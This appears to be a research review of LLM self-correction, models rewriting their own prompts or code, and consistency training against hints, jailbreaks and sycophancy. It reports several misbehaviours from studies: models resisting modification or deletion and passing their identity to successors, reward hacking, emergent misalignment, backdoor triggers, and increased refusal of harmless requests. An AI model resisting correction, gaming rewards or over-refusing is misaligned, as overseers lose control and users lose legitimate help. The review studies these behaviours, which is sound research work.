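Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, found that reasoning models can lose accuracy when they revise their own answers. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. One round of Self-Refine lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 84.7% to 52.0%, because the model fixed a third of its mistakes but spoiled 45% of its right answers. OpenAI's o3-mini fixed about 85% of its mistakes and spoiled only 13% of its right answers, but its accuracy stayed at 86.7% because it spoiled as many answers as it fixed.

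The correction procedure can also cause failures. A checklist-based method cut o3-mini's score on the same puzzles from 86.7% to zero. This looks more like the result of answers in an unusable form than a loss of arithmetic ability. Wan and colleagues' own method, in which the model first restates the problem in general terms, raised o3-mini's average over five tasks from 73% to 78% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 72%.

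Zhang's results for Phi-4-reasoning-plus are less dramatic. On 1,319 mathematics problems, the model corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right answers wrong. But about half of its first attempts were cut off for length before the reasoning was finished, so the result is little evidence of how the model would do with enough space.

More recent models are very good at correcting errors that someone points out. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for texts that met exact requirements, such as a set word count and certain phrases. After each draft, a program listed every requirement the text still failed, and the model could revise up to eight times. The final success rate was 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.0% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model.

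Size alone didn't determine which models succeeded. On the length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 79.4% of the time and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 30.0%. Differences in first drafts don't fully explain such gaps, because when Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B both started from Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen 15.8%. Failing models often returned to a text they had already tried.

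This test removes both difficulties that hurt the models when they worked alone. The program finds the errors, and it stops the revision as soon as a draft meets every requirement, so a model cannot spoil a finished text. The scores also include first drafts that needed no revision. The scores show that the best models can act on accurate criticism, but not that they would have noticed the errors themselves.

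### Arguing for one option and choosing the other

Some errors are contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered small Qwen3 models a choice between money now and more money later. In some tests, the models had to answer as a person dependent on heroin. Given this role and a choice between $14 today and $280 in 19 days, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer the $14, gave a reason for wanting the money immediately, and then answered "LATER".

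In another case, the model had to choose between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days. When the larger sum was $924, its reasoning favored taking the money today, and it answered "NOW". When the sum was $925, its reasoning was almost the same, but it answered "LATER".

Each answer contradicted text already in the model's context, but the model did not go back and correct it. These are selected examples from one small model playing a role, and the researchers give no rate, so they show only that such contradictions can happen. They also show why writing out reasons need not make choices more coherent. If the final answer depends only partly on the argument, improving the argument won't necessarily change the answer.

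It is also not obvious whether the model should change its answer or its reasoning. Most people would consider $280 in 19 days better than $14, so the model could become consistent by keeping its answer and discarding its reasoning. Keeping the reasoning and taking the $14 would be just as consistent, but much worse for the person it was playing.

Reasoning can also make a model's choices more uniform without making them more sensible. With no assigned persona, Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasons and chose $31 today over $85 in a week. It still chose the $31 when the later sum was $620, again because immediate money would be useful. Without written reasoning, some later sum changed the model's choice in 26 of 27 questions. With written reasoning, this happened in only 10, even though the sums tested went up to 20 times the immediate payment.

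### Correct answers and compatible commitments

Nearly all of these experiments test whether a model can replace a wrong answer with a right one, which is different from making its own commitments agree. A model that gives the same wrong answer however a question is worded is inaccurate but consistent. If it corrects itself in one conversation and repeats the mistake in the next, it has become less consistent.

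No single choice in a preference cycle is the wrong one, so the quantities *b* and *f* don't apply. If someone shows a model its own cycle of parrot, bicycle and holiday, the model can't tell which choice to reverse by checking its arithmetic. A model could therefore be excellent at finding mistakes in a proof and still not tend to look for cycles among its preferences, or to treat any it found as a problem.

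Some of the skill may carry over, since both tasks require a model to notice that two statements conflict. Filbry and colleagues found that models already do this fairly well with probabilities when they can see their earlier answers. Choices between fixed options may be harder to change. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form and let them revise up to five times. In the multiple-choice form, the models kept most of their right answers but rarely changed a wrong first choice. In the open-ended form, they changed their answers more often, correcting some and making others worse. Most studies of preferences use choices between two options, so a model shown its own cycle might defend each choice again. But the models Rahmani and colleagues tested were mostly small, and newer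 ones may change their choices more readily.

A model's explanation of its own mistake does not reliably predict its other answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* compares such explanations with the same model's accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and finds that they can fail to match. Even if a model explains away a contradiction convincingly, researchers still need to ask the original questions again in new conversations to see whether its answers have changed.

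The evidence about where checking comes from favours the view that training removes the inconsistencies it penalizes. Models that saw few corrections in training left errors in their own text that they could correct in someone else's, and training on a few thousand examples of correction removed much of this difference. Reasoning training rewards right answers, and checking can produce more of them. Qwen3-32B checks its text in one mode and almost never in the other, which would be odd if checking came from a general goal of being right. But the examples from other subjects improved correction in mathematics, so the effect of training extended well beyond the material used.

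In the experiments described here, the pressure to correct errors came from a prompt, a checking program or a reward. The corrections that models made in use also fall short of self-repair, because they left the models' parameters unchanged. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) calls this inference refinement. Defenders of self-repair can reply that a habit learned for one purpose may later serve another. An agent that learned to check calculations because this earned reward might also check its goals, as Seth Herd expects of more capable systems. If it did so reliably, it would have the error detection that self-repair needs.

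## What models do when they can rewrite their own instructions

A model can make a correction last by writing it into its system prompt, the instructions it reads before each conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from 2024 and 2025 rewrite theirs.

### Drafting, testing and stopping

Each run began with an empty prompt. The model wrote a draft, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and recorded what it found. It could then adopt the draft as the next version, discard it, or declare itself finished.

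Stroganov framed the task in three ways. In one, the model had no goal and was free to do nothing. In the other two, it had to make itself "happier" or "better", and it decided what the word meant. Each model completed three runs under each framing, 54 in all, and most runs were limited to 20 versions. The model declared itself finished in 31 of the 54 runs.

| Model | Runs the model declared finished | Average number of versions | Drafts discarded |
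|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 3.6% |

Models also finished more often when they had no goal (15 of 18 runs) than when they had to become happier (9) or better (7). But the Claude models finished under every framing, and GPT-4o almost never did.

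Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to see whether the limit had hidden a natural stopping point. The model wrote 101 versions and still didn't finish. Its prompt stayed at roughly 200 to 300 words, and about 30% of its distinct words changed with each version. GPT-4o described the change between versions 49 and 50 as a "remarkable evolution". It had replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", and kept the same eight sections.

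Opus adopted 25 of its 88 drafts, while GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252. A model that rejects its drafts is more likely to conclude that it has nothing left to improve and stop, though Gemini discarded almost half of its drafts and seldom stopped. Stopping doesn't show that a model is consistent. In one run, Opus stopped because it had found no clear failures in 19 varied tests, which could mean that its values didn't conflict or that the tests were poorly suited to finding conflicts.

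### Whether the revisions were improvements

To check the revisions made under the "better" framing, Stroganov took questions that the models had used in their own tests and generated new answers with the old and new prompts. The same model then judged which answer was better, without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a verdict counted only if the two matched. Gemini was no longer available for this audit.

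| Model | New version better | Old version better | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The good result for Opus comes mostly from its first prompts, which the audit compared with having no prompt. Only four of its ten comparisons involved a later revision, and the new version won two of these and lost one. Across all five models, the first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons. GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the old version's shorter, more focused answers.

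GPT-4o's row is harder to interpret because GPT-4o was also the judge. In all 20 comparisons, its verdict depended on which answer came first. If the revisions only swapped words, the answers would have been about equally good, and GPT-4o often chooses by order when it rates two options equally. But a judge with a strong enough bias toward one position would give the same result even if the revisions had improved the prompt. There was no outside standard to decide between these explanations.

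The models' own tests were even weaker. Stroganov searched 631 notes and explanations from these runs and found none in which a model considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance, and no model repeated a test to check.

### Which values lasted

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in at least five of each model's nine runs, usually from the first version. Other values appeared in some versions and disappeared from later ones. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later version had no words for at least one of four values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version had mentioned. The Claude models dropped these words while shortening their prompts, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini kept adding some and removing others.

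Final prompts written by the same model shared more values than those written by different models. The average overlap (the share of all the values in two prompts that appear in both) was 0.59 within a model and 0.48 between models. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without a system prompt. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers, though for Grok the difference was only 0.03. The models seem mostly to have written down values they already had from training.

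These results describe what the prompts contain, not whether a model behaved more honestly with the word "honesty" in its prompt than without it. The weights never changed, and each model may have had hidden instructions from its provider. With only three runs per framing, one different outcome would change a model's finishing rate by 33 percentage points. The models are at least a generation old.

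### Whether any model removed a conflict between its values

Stroganov reports no cases of self-repair, where a model finds two of its values in conflict and changes one without being asked to. None of the framings asked models to look for contradictions, so any repair would have been spontaneous. But the analysis only counted and classified the values in each prompt, so it could have missed a model resolving a conflict.

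Sonnet came closest, in a run where it had to make itself happier. It cut its prompt from 371 words in the second version to eight in the sixth: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The first phrase ranks truth above performance, so the model can use it when the two conflict. But Sonnet had already written that phrase by the third version, and it explained the later cuts by calling instructions on how to apply its values "overhead". The cuts resemble Ngo's value systematization, in which an agent simplifies its values, but a wish for brevity explains them as well as a wish for consistency does.

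Gemini criticized its earlier versions more openly. In one happiness run it gave itself a series of characters, including the Weaver and the Gardener. It objected that the Gardener carried "a subtle burden of responsibility", so it seems to have noticed that a role meant to bring joy also got in the way of joy. But Gemini replaced the Weaver with the Gardener three times in this run, and twice it then gave up the Gardener and eventually returned to the Weaver. If adopting a new version means preferring it to the old one, this looks more like a preference cycle than the repair of one, although the Weaver's instructions were not identical each time.

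GPT-5.1 left an apparent conflict in its instructions. In one of its happiness runs, the twentieth version described the model as "an AI system, not a sentient being" and also gave it "a soft, abiding gladness". The gladness could be read as a tone of voice, but a model looking for contradictions would have had reason to explain how the two statements fit together.

Opus did correct a factual error about its own instructions, though this required no change to its values. A test copy complained that its instructions mentioned sycophancy several times. The Opus instance running the test pointed out that the word didn't appear in them, and the copy admitted that it had made the claim up.

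The models' choice of tests may explain some of this. Under the "better" framing, 50% to 87% of test conversations, depending on the model, contained routine requests for help, which seldom bring two values into conflict. Ethically difficult cases would do so more often, but Opus, which used them most, included them in only 21% of its tests.

Claude Opus 5, a newer model, could also rewrite its instructions in a study of coding agents. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave each agent a short statement of values and had it improve a program over 15 sessions. One statement favoured bold changes and another caution. On a problem from a programming contest, the researchers also let the agents rewrite their statements between sessions. Score differences between agents that had started with different values shrank to about a third.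 Agents that began with bold values did worse than when the statement was fixed, and cautious ones did better.

Most of the rewritten statements became task-specific, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. Liang and colleagues don't report that any agent removed a conflict. Since the best-performing values got worse, the agents weren't simply finding the values that earned the highest score. They may have drifted back toward the model's usual way of working, as the prompts in Stroganov's study mostly reflected what each model already valued.

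### Systems that edit their code or training data

Other systems make deeper changes to themselves, but researchers decide in advance what counts as an improvement. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it, and a program fine-tunes the model on that list. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of list that led to the best answers.

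With this method, a seven-billion-parameter model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 39.7% after training on lists it wrote before the reinforcement learning. Training on a fact's consequences could also make a model more consistent, since fine-tuning and editing often teach a model a new fact without teaching it what follows from that fact. But the researchers instructed the model to write those consequences, and they rewarded it only for correct answers about the passage.

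SEAL could also create new inconsistencies. When the model updated itself on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. Zweiger and colleagues had not trained it to retain old knowledge, and they suggest penalizing such losses. If an update spoils one of two related answers, the two may then contradict each other, and the reward does not discourage this.

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code but not its language model. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. A coding agent studies the record of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system keeps every new agent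 that can still edit code, and agents with higher test scores are more likely to produce the next ones.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. One new feature made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best. This could make results less erratic, but the system selected it because it raised the score. An agent that became more consistent without solving more problems would be no more likely to be used as the basis for new versions. The researchers suggest that such a system could also improve its safety or transparency if its evaluation measured them.

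Later systems have more control over how they improve themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents partly by how well their descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works on a problem. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. Accuracy on new papers rose from zero to 71%, although the first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

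The improved agents had made lasting changes to their own code, replacing vague advice, such as to be rigorous, with checklists and explicit decision rules. The researchers describe the resulting judgments as more consistent, and this is the closest any of these systems came to self-repair. But the changes survived because they helped the agents match the conferences' decisions, and in the main experiments the agents couldn't alter the scoring or the rule for choosing which agents to develop further. If the conferences had judged similar papers inconsistently, an agent could have scored higher by learning to do the same.

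Researchers in this field count a system as self-improving even if it doesn't choose its own aim. Yang and colleagues call a process self-improvement if it runs repeatedly without continuous human supervision, and they allow outside programs to judge the results. By that definition, SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine improve themselves. Their results still fit the view that training removes the inconsistencies it penalizes, except that here a benchmark score replaces the penalty.

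### Whether a model would accept a repair

A model that could repair itself might still refuse if it saw the change as a threat. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested how a model's description of itself affects its willingness to be modified. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to. For example, one version learned that it was its weights, and another that it was its preferences. The training data contained 1,200 short dialogues for each self-description and expressed no wishes or intentions.

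The models then had to approve or reject a proposed change. In one case, an update would replace the model's stable preferences with a different set that also met the team's requirements. Models more often rejected the change that would end whatever they had learned to identify with, and the table shows by how much.

| What "I" refers to | Proposed change | Increase in rejections (percentage points) |
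|---|---|---|
| The weights | Replace them and delete all copies | 45 |
| The running process | End it and start another | 52 |
| The model family | Delete its other members and develop no more | 27 |
| The goal | Replace it with another | 8 |
| The preferences | Replace them with another set | 24 |

Rejections fell in 14 of the 20 other combinations of self-description and proposed change, so the training didn't make the models more resistant to change in general.

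These results are only indirect evidence about repair, because the new preferences were different but no more consistent than the old ones. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models are more opposed to having their values reversed is indirect for the same reason. A model with no reason to accept an arbitrary replacement might still accept a change that stopped it from working against itself. But the models that identified with their preferences had learned that changing those preferences would produce a different individual. A model that took this literally would also object to a change that removed a preference cycle.

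A model that identified with its goal might react differently. If two of its preferences kept it from reaching the goal, it could change one of them and remain itself by its own definition. Self-repair may therefore depend partly on what developers teach a model about its identity, but Hao and Ho didn't test this.

The models only chose between options in imagined scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each version once. One of the five original models, gpt-oss-120b, usually declined to answer. It reached a decision on the change of preferences in only 12 of 64 attempts, so its starting point is uncertain.

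Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a successor. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to train it as their own continuation in 43% to 48% of responses, compared with 4% for the original models. In another scenario, the model could give the successor its own preferences or different ones. The models trained to identify with their preferences passed them on in 96% of responses, and the original models did so about as often. Passing on preferences makes a successor consistent with its predecessor, but the successor would also inherit any preference cycle.

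There appears to be no published case of an AI system changing itself or a successor to be more consistent without instructions or a score that favoured the change. Public accounts of AI agents doing research for their developers appear to contain none either. This absence is weak evidence against self-repair, because companies publish only part of what those agents do and few researchers have looked for such cases. Stroganov's runs came closest to giving models the opportunity, but the models started with an empty prompt, which contained no conflict to repair.

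## Whether trained consistency spreads beyond what was trained

Ordinary training scores answers one at a time, so researchers often can't tell which contradictions it penalized. Consistency training makes this clearer, because the developer chooses which prompts should get the same answer. Researchers can then check whether the model also becomes consistent on prompts the developer left out.

### One question with and without a hint

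Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the objective as an average distance, which training tries to reduce:

E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ].

Here x is a question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is whatever should match, and d measures how far apart the two results are. E is the average over questions and presentations.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of prompts. For example, the plain prompt is "What is 2 + 2? (A): 4 (B): 5", and the other prompt puts the hint "A math expert usually answers (B)" before the same question. A model that answers A to the plain prompt and B to the hinted one is inconsistent.

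The formula doesn't determine which answer should change, because a model that answered B both times would also have a distance of zero. In practice, developers use the model's original response to the plain prompt as the target. They therefore make the choice that a self-repairing agent would have to make for itself. The methods differ in what they match:

| Method | What should be the same with and without the hint |
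|---|---|
| Answer matching | The text of the answer |
| Activation matching | The numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next |
| MLP matching | The numbers inside each layer's feed-forward block |
| Attention matching | How much weight the network gives to each earlier token |
| Rate matching | How often the model gives the hinted answer |

Answer matching, which James Chua and colleagues introduced, is ordinary fine-tuning. The model answers the plain prompt, and the developer trains it to give that answer to the hinted prompt. Activation matching uses no answers at all. It minimizes the average of

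‖h(hinted) − h₀(plain)‖²,

where h is the list of numbers at a given layer and token, and h₀ is the same list in the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens that follow the hint, which in this example are the question and its options.

Irpan and colleagues first tested this idea without training. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts containing hints and replaced its internal activations with those from the same prompts without hints. The model then resisted wrong hints 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations in a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

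### Fewer jailbreaks and more refusals

Irpan and colleagues applied both methods to Gemini 2.5 Flash with its extended reasoning switched off. They trained it to resist sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and, separately, jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it).

| Measure | Before | Answer matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
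| Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Gemini had little sycophancy to remove, but both methods raised Gemma 3 27B's resistance to it from 67.8% to about 80%. The test questions came from a different collection than the training questions, so the effect spread to new questions. The jailbreak tests also included some disguises not used in training.

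After training, the model also refused more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, a side effect shown in the last two rows. For the jailbreak training, the researchers had kept only examples in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. Every target was therefore a refusal, so a general tendency to refuse would have reduced the loss. The increase in refusals also came partly from how the researchers chose the final model, since other settings gave smaller safety gains with fewer unnecessary refusals.

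### Training against one failure and testing another

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced MLP matching and attention matching, and applied consistency training to four more failures. A model may take on the identity of a historical figure after reading facts about that person. It may complete a harmful answer if an attacker writes its first words (a prefill attack). It may produce distressed text after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. A phrase from its earlier training may also bring back harmful behaviour that otherwise stays hidden.

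Some fixes spread widely within one kind of failure. For the historical figures, the training prompts contained only facts about Hitler, but the tests covered 44 figures. Answer matching and MLP matching stopped the model from adopting any of these identities. For the hidden behaviour, answer matching worked on rewordings of the trigger phrase and indirect references to it.

Gautam and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 27B against one failure and tested it on others. Lower numbers are better, and the sycophancy scores are relative to the untrained model.

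| Trained against | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLP matching) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (answer matching) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (answer matching) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy and cut frustration by about four fifths, though the training data contained neither. The researchers suggest that some of these failures share a structure, in which confident but misleading text pushes the model in the wrong direction. But the jailbreak training didn't make this model any better at resisting the jailbreaks in the test, which is a problem for that explanation.

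Training against frustration nearly doubled how often jailbreaks succeeded. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which helps when a user is dissatisfied but not when a request is dangerous. If they are right, the training spread a way of behaving rather than a tendency to be consistent.

### Hints that are right

A model that ignores every hint gives the same answer with and without one, but it also ignores good advice. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether trained models could follow good hints and ignore bad ones. They applied answer, activation, attention and rate matching to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 1,213 questions, each preceded by a hint such as "I believe the answer is B".

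All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often. The test of correct hints used questions that the models got wrong without help, and hinted at either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both kinds far less often, and the drops were about the same size. Across the four methods, the drop for correct hints minus the drop for wrong hints ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points.

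This result fits the objective, which penalizes any change of answer, justified or not. Only 239 of the training hints were correct, about as many as random guessing would produce, so ignoring them was sensible in training. But when a user knows something relevant, Bayes' theorem requires the model to change its probabilities. Training can therefore make a model more consistent by this measure while making its use of evidence less coherent.

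Gupta and colleagues tried to correct this by changing the targets of answer matching. One version moved the targets toward the hinted answer to allow for the chance that the hint was right. Another used the answer key to correct wrong targets whenever the hint was right. Both versions mostly weakened the overall effect, and neither taught the models to follow correct hints while resisting wrong ones.

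The effect of training also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, the hint always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, activation and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints, and answer matching made Llama follow them more than before. Differences in hint strength don't explain this, because among hints that the original Llama followed about equally often, activation matching removed 82% of the hints' effect when they came before the answer options and 17% when they came after. The main exception was rate matching on Llama, whose effect depended much less on position.

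Changing the hint's wording mattered less than changing its position. When the hint came before the answer options, the models resisted unfamiliar wordings about as well as familiar ones. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues' models, described earlier, applied family relations to new people but did much worse when the order of the names changed. Training reduced the influence of five other kinds of hint, such as a planted earlier answer or a misleading argument, less than it reduced the influence of the trained hint. With Llama, answer matching barely reduced the influence of these other hints.

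When the researchers trained on hints in all four positions, answer matching also worked on hints at the end of the prompt, but on Llama its effect on hints at the start fell by half.

### Agreement with the model's own majority

The target can also come from several wordings of a question instead of a plain prompt. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model toward the answer it gives to more than half of the wordings, without telling it which answer is correct. A further penalty moves the model's less confident responses toward its more confident ones.

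The tests used Qwen2.5 3B and 11 sets of language questions, each with 4 to 15 wordings. Agreement between wordings rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points, and F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9 points. An older method, which pulls all the wordings toward their average instead of the majority, slightly reduced agreement.

These gains spread to new material. When the researchers trained on one set and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations, and the average gain across all 80 was 7.5 points. Training on some wordings also improved agreement on others. F1 rose in 74 of the 80 combinations, so in at least ten the model became more accurate without becoming more consistent. Part of the gain in agreement on new material may come from the model getting better at answering this type of question.

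The method relies on the majority answer being right. Majority answers were especially unreliable on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% but F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

Repeated training could make this problem worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. In each round, it takes the majority answer from three attempts and learns to give each answer as often as that answer wins the vote. If p is the current share of right answers, the share after one more round is 3p² − 2p³. The share rises from 60% to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97% over five rounds. A model that starts at 40% falls to 3% over the same five rounds, becoming as consistent as the first model but nearly always wrong. In the extreme, as Hejabi and colleagues note, a model could achieve high agreement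 by giving the same answer to every question.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to give equally informative recommendations to people who differ only in, for example, gender. They report less variation after training. But two recommendations can contain the same amount of information and still disagree, so rewarding equal information may not remove contradictions.

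### When agreement strengthens a fault

Africa and Mani worked out when choosing among a model's own answers makes a fault more common. A model produces k answers to a prompt, a rule scores them, and training uses the one with the highest score, S. Let M be 1 if an answer shows the fault and 0 if it doesn't, and let

η(s) = P(M = 1 | S = s)

be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η rises with the score, or at least never falls, the selected answer shows the fault at least as often as a random answer does, and a larger k can only strengthen this effect. If η falls with the score, selection makes the fault rarer.

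For example, suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and each training example is whichever of three answers the model is most confident in. If the model is always more confident in flattering answers, an honest one is chosen only when all three are honest, so 87.5% of the training examples flatter the user. If it is always more confident in honest answers, 12.5% do.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned open-weight models to have one of four faults and then applied seven consistency methods. The faults included reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that follows narrow training, such as on risky financial advice. Some models learned a spurious correlation, such as one between a restaurant's rating and whether its review mentions the ambiance. The last two columns show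 the average change in percentage points.

| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer, all methods | Activation matching | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani found that sycophancy increased, the opposite of what Irpan and colleagues found. Irpan and colleagues started with normal models that usually answered plain prompts well, whereas Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the answers used as targets were often sycophantic too. The increase also came mainly from base models. In a comparison of Llama models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and hardly changed in the post-trained versions.

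Africa and Mani's condition explains little of these effects. In most cases, high-scoring answers were about as likely to show the fault as low-scoring ones. For reward hacking, training on a single unselected answer worked about as well as training on one chosen from several. The researchers conclude that the main cause is probably how the training answers as a whole differ from the model's usual output. Selection may still matter for sycophancy, which barely changed after training on unselected answers but rose by 7.8 points when the model revised its own drafts.

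They also suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that stay the same across situations and weakens those that vary. As evidence, they report that a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much in their answers on reward hacking as on sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's behaviour across situations.

Consistency training also affected behavior other than the fault being studied. On a separate test of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

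### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common without rewarding it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is 1 if an attempt has the trait and 0 if not, w is how strongly training reinforces the attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to earn more reward.

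Suppose a model compares its answer with its earlier statements in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, the others succeed 40% of the time, and training reinforces only successes. The covariance between comparing and succeeding is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.032, and the average success rate is 0.44. Dividing the first by the second gives an increase of about 7.3 percentage points, so the model now compares its statements in about 27.3% of attempts. If the model never compares its statements, the covariance is zero and the habit can't spread.

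*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* illustrates the effect with a simulated model that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The rewards were the same in every condition, and only the trait's correlation with them varied. The trait became more common when it correlated with high reward and rarer when it correlated with low reward.

That simulated model stores its choices for each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all prompts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which a key usually works but the evidence sometimes favours a hammer. In one training run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching to it under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The title's claim therefore seems to hold for the run as a whole but not for each decision. The paper also concludes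 that this training improves the model's decisions without making it a better Bayesian.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a similar framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward and does that. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking outcompetes other strategies if training is varied enough, even when it is very rare at first.

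A general strategy can benefit from all of the training, while a local habit benefits only from training in its own environment. If a developer spreads the same amount of training over 100 environments instead of 10, each local habit gets a tenth as much training.

Varied training should therefore favour a general habit of checking for contradictions over many local fixes, but only if the model already checks sometimes and checking raises the reward in many environments. Mathematics and programming probably meet these conditions, but preferences, such as choosing between a parrot and a bicycle, don't because no answer is correct. Rewarding each attempt separately also can't directly select for agreement between conversations.

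A general strategy for earning reward does not necessarily make a model consistent, and could even make it less so. If one grader rewards cautious advice and another rewards bold advice, a model that works out what each one rewards will give them contradictory advice.

Reinforcement learning can also spread desirable traits widely. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved several measures of alignment. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, including gains in subjects outside the training data, but found much weaker effects in other models.

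### How far the penalty explains the results

The results on hint position fit the view that only penalized inconsistencies disappear. Defining the penalized kind in advance as "a hint before the question" would have predicted most of what Gupta and colleagues found. The loss of correct hints also fits, because the training penalized the model for following them.

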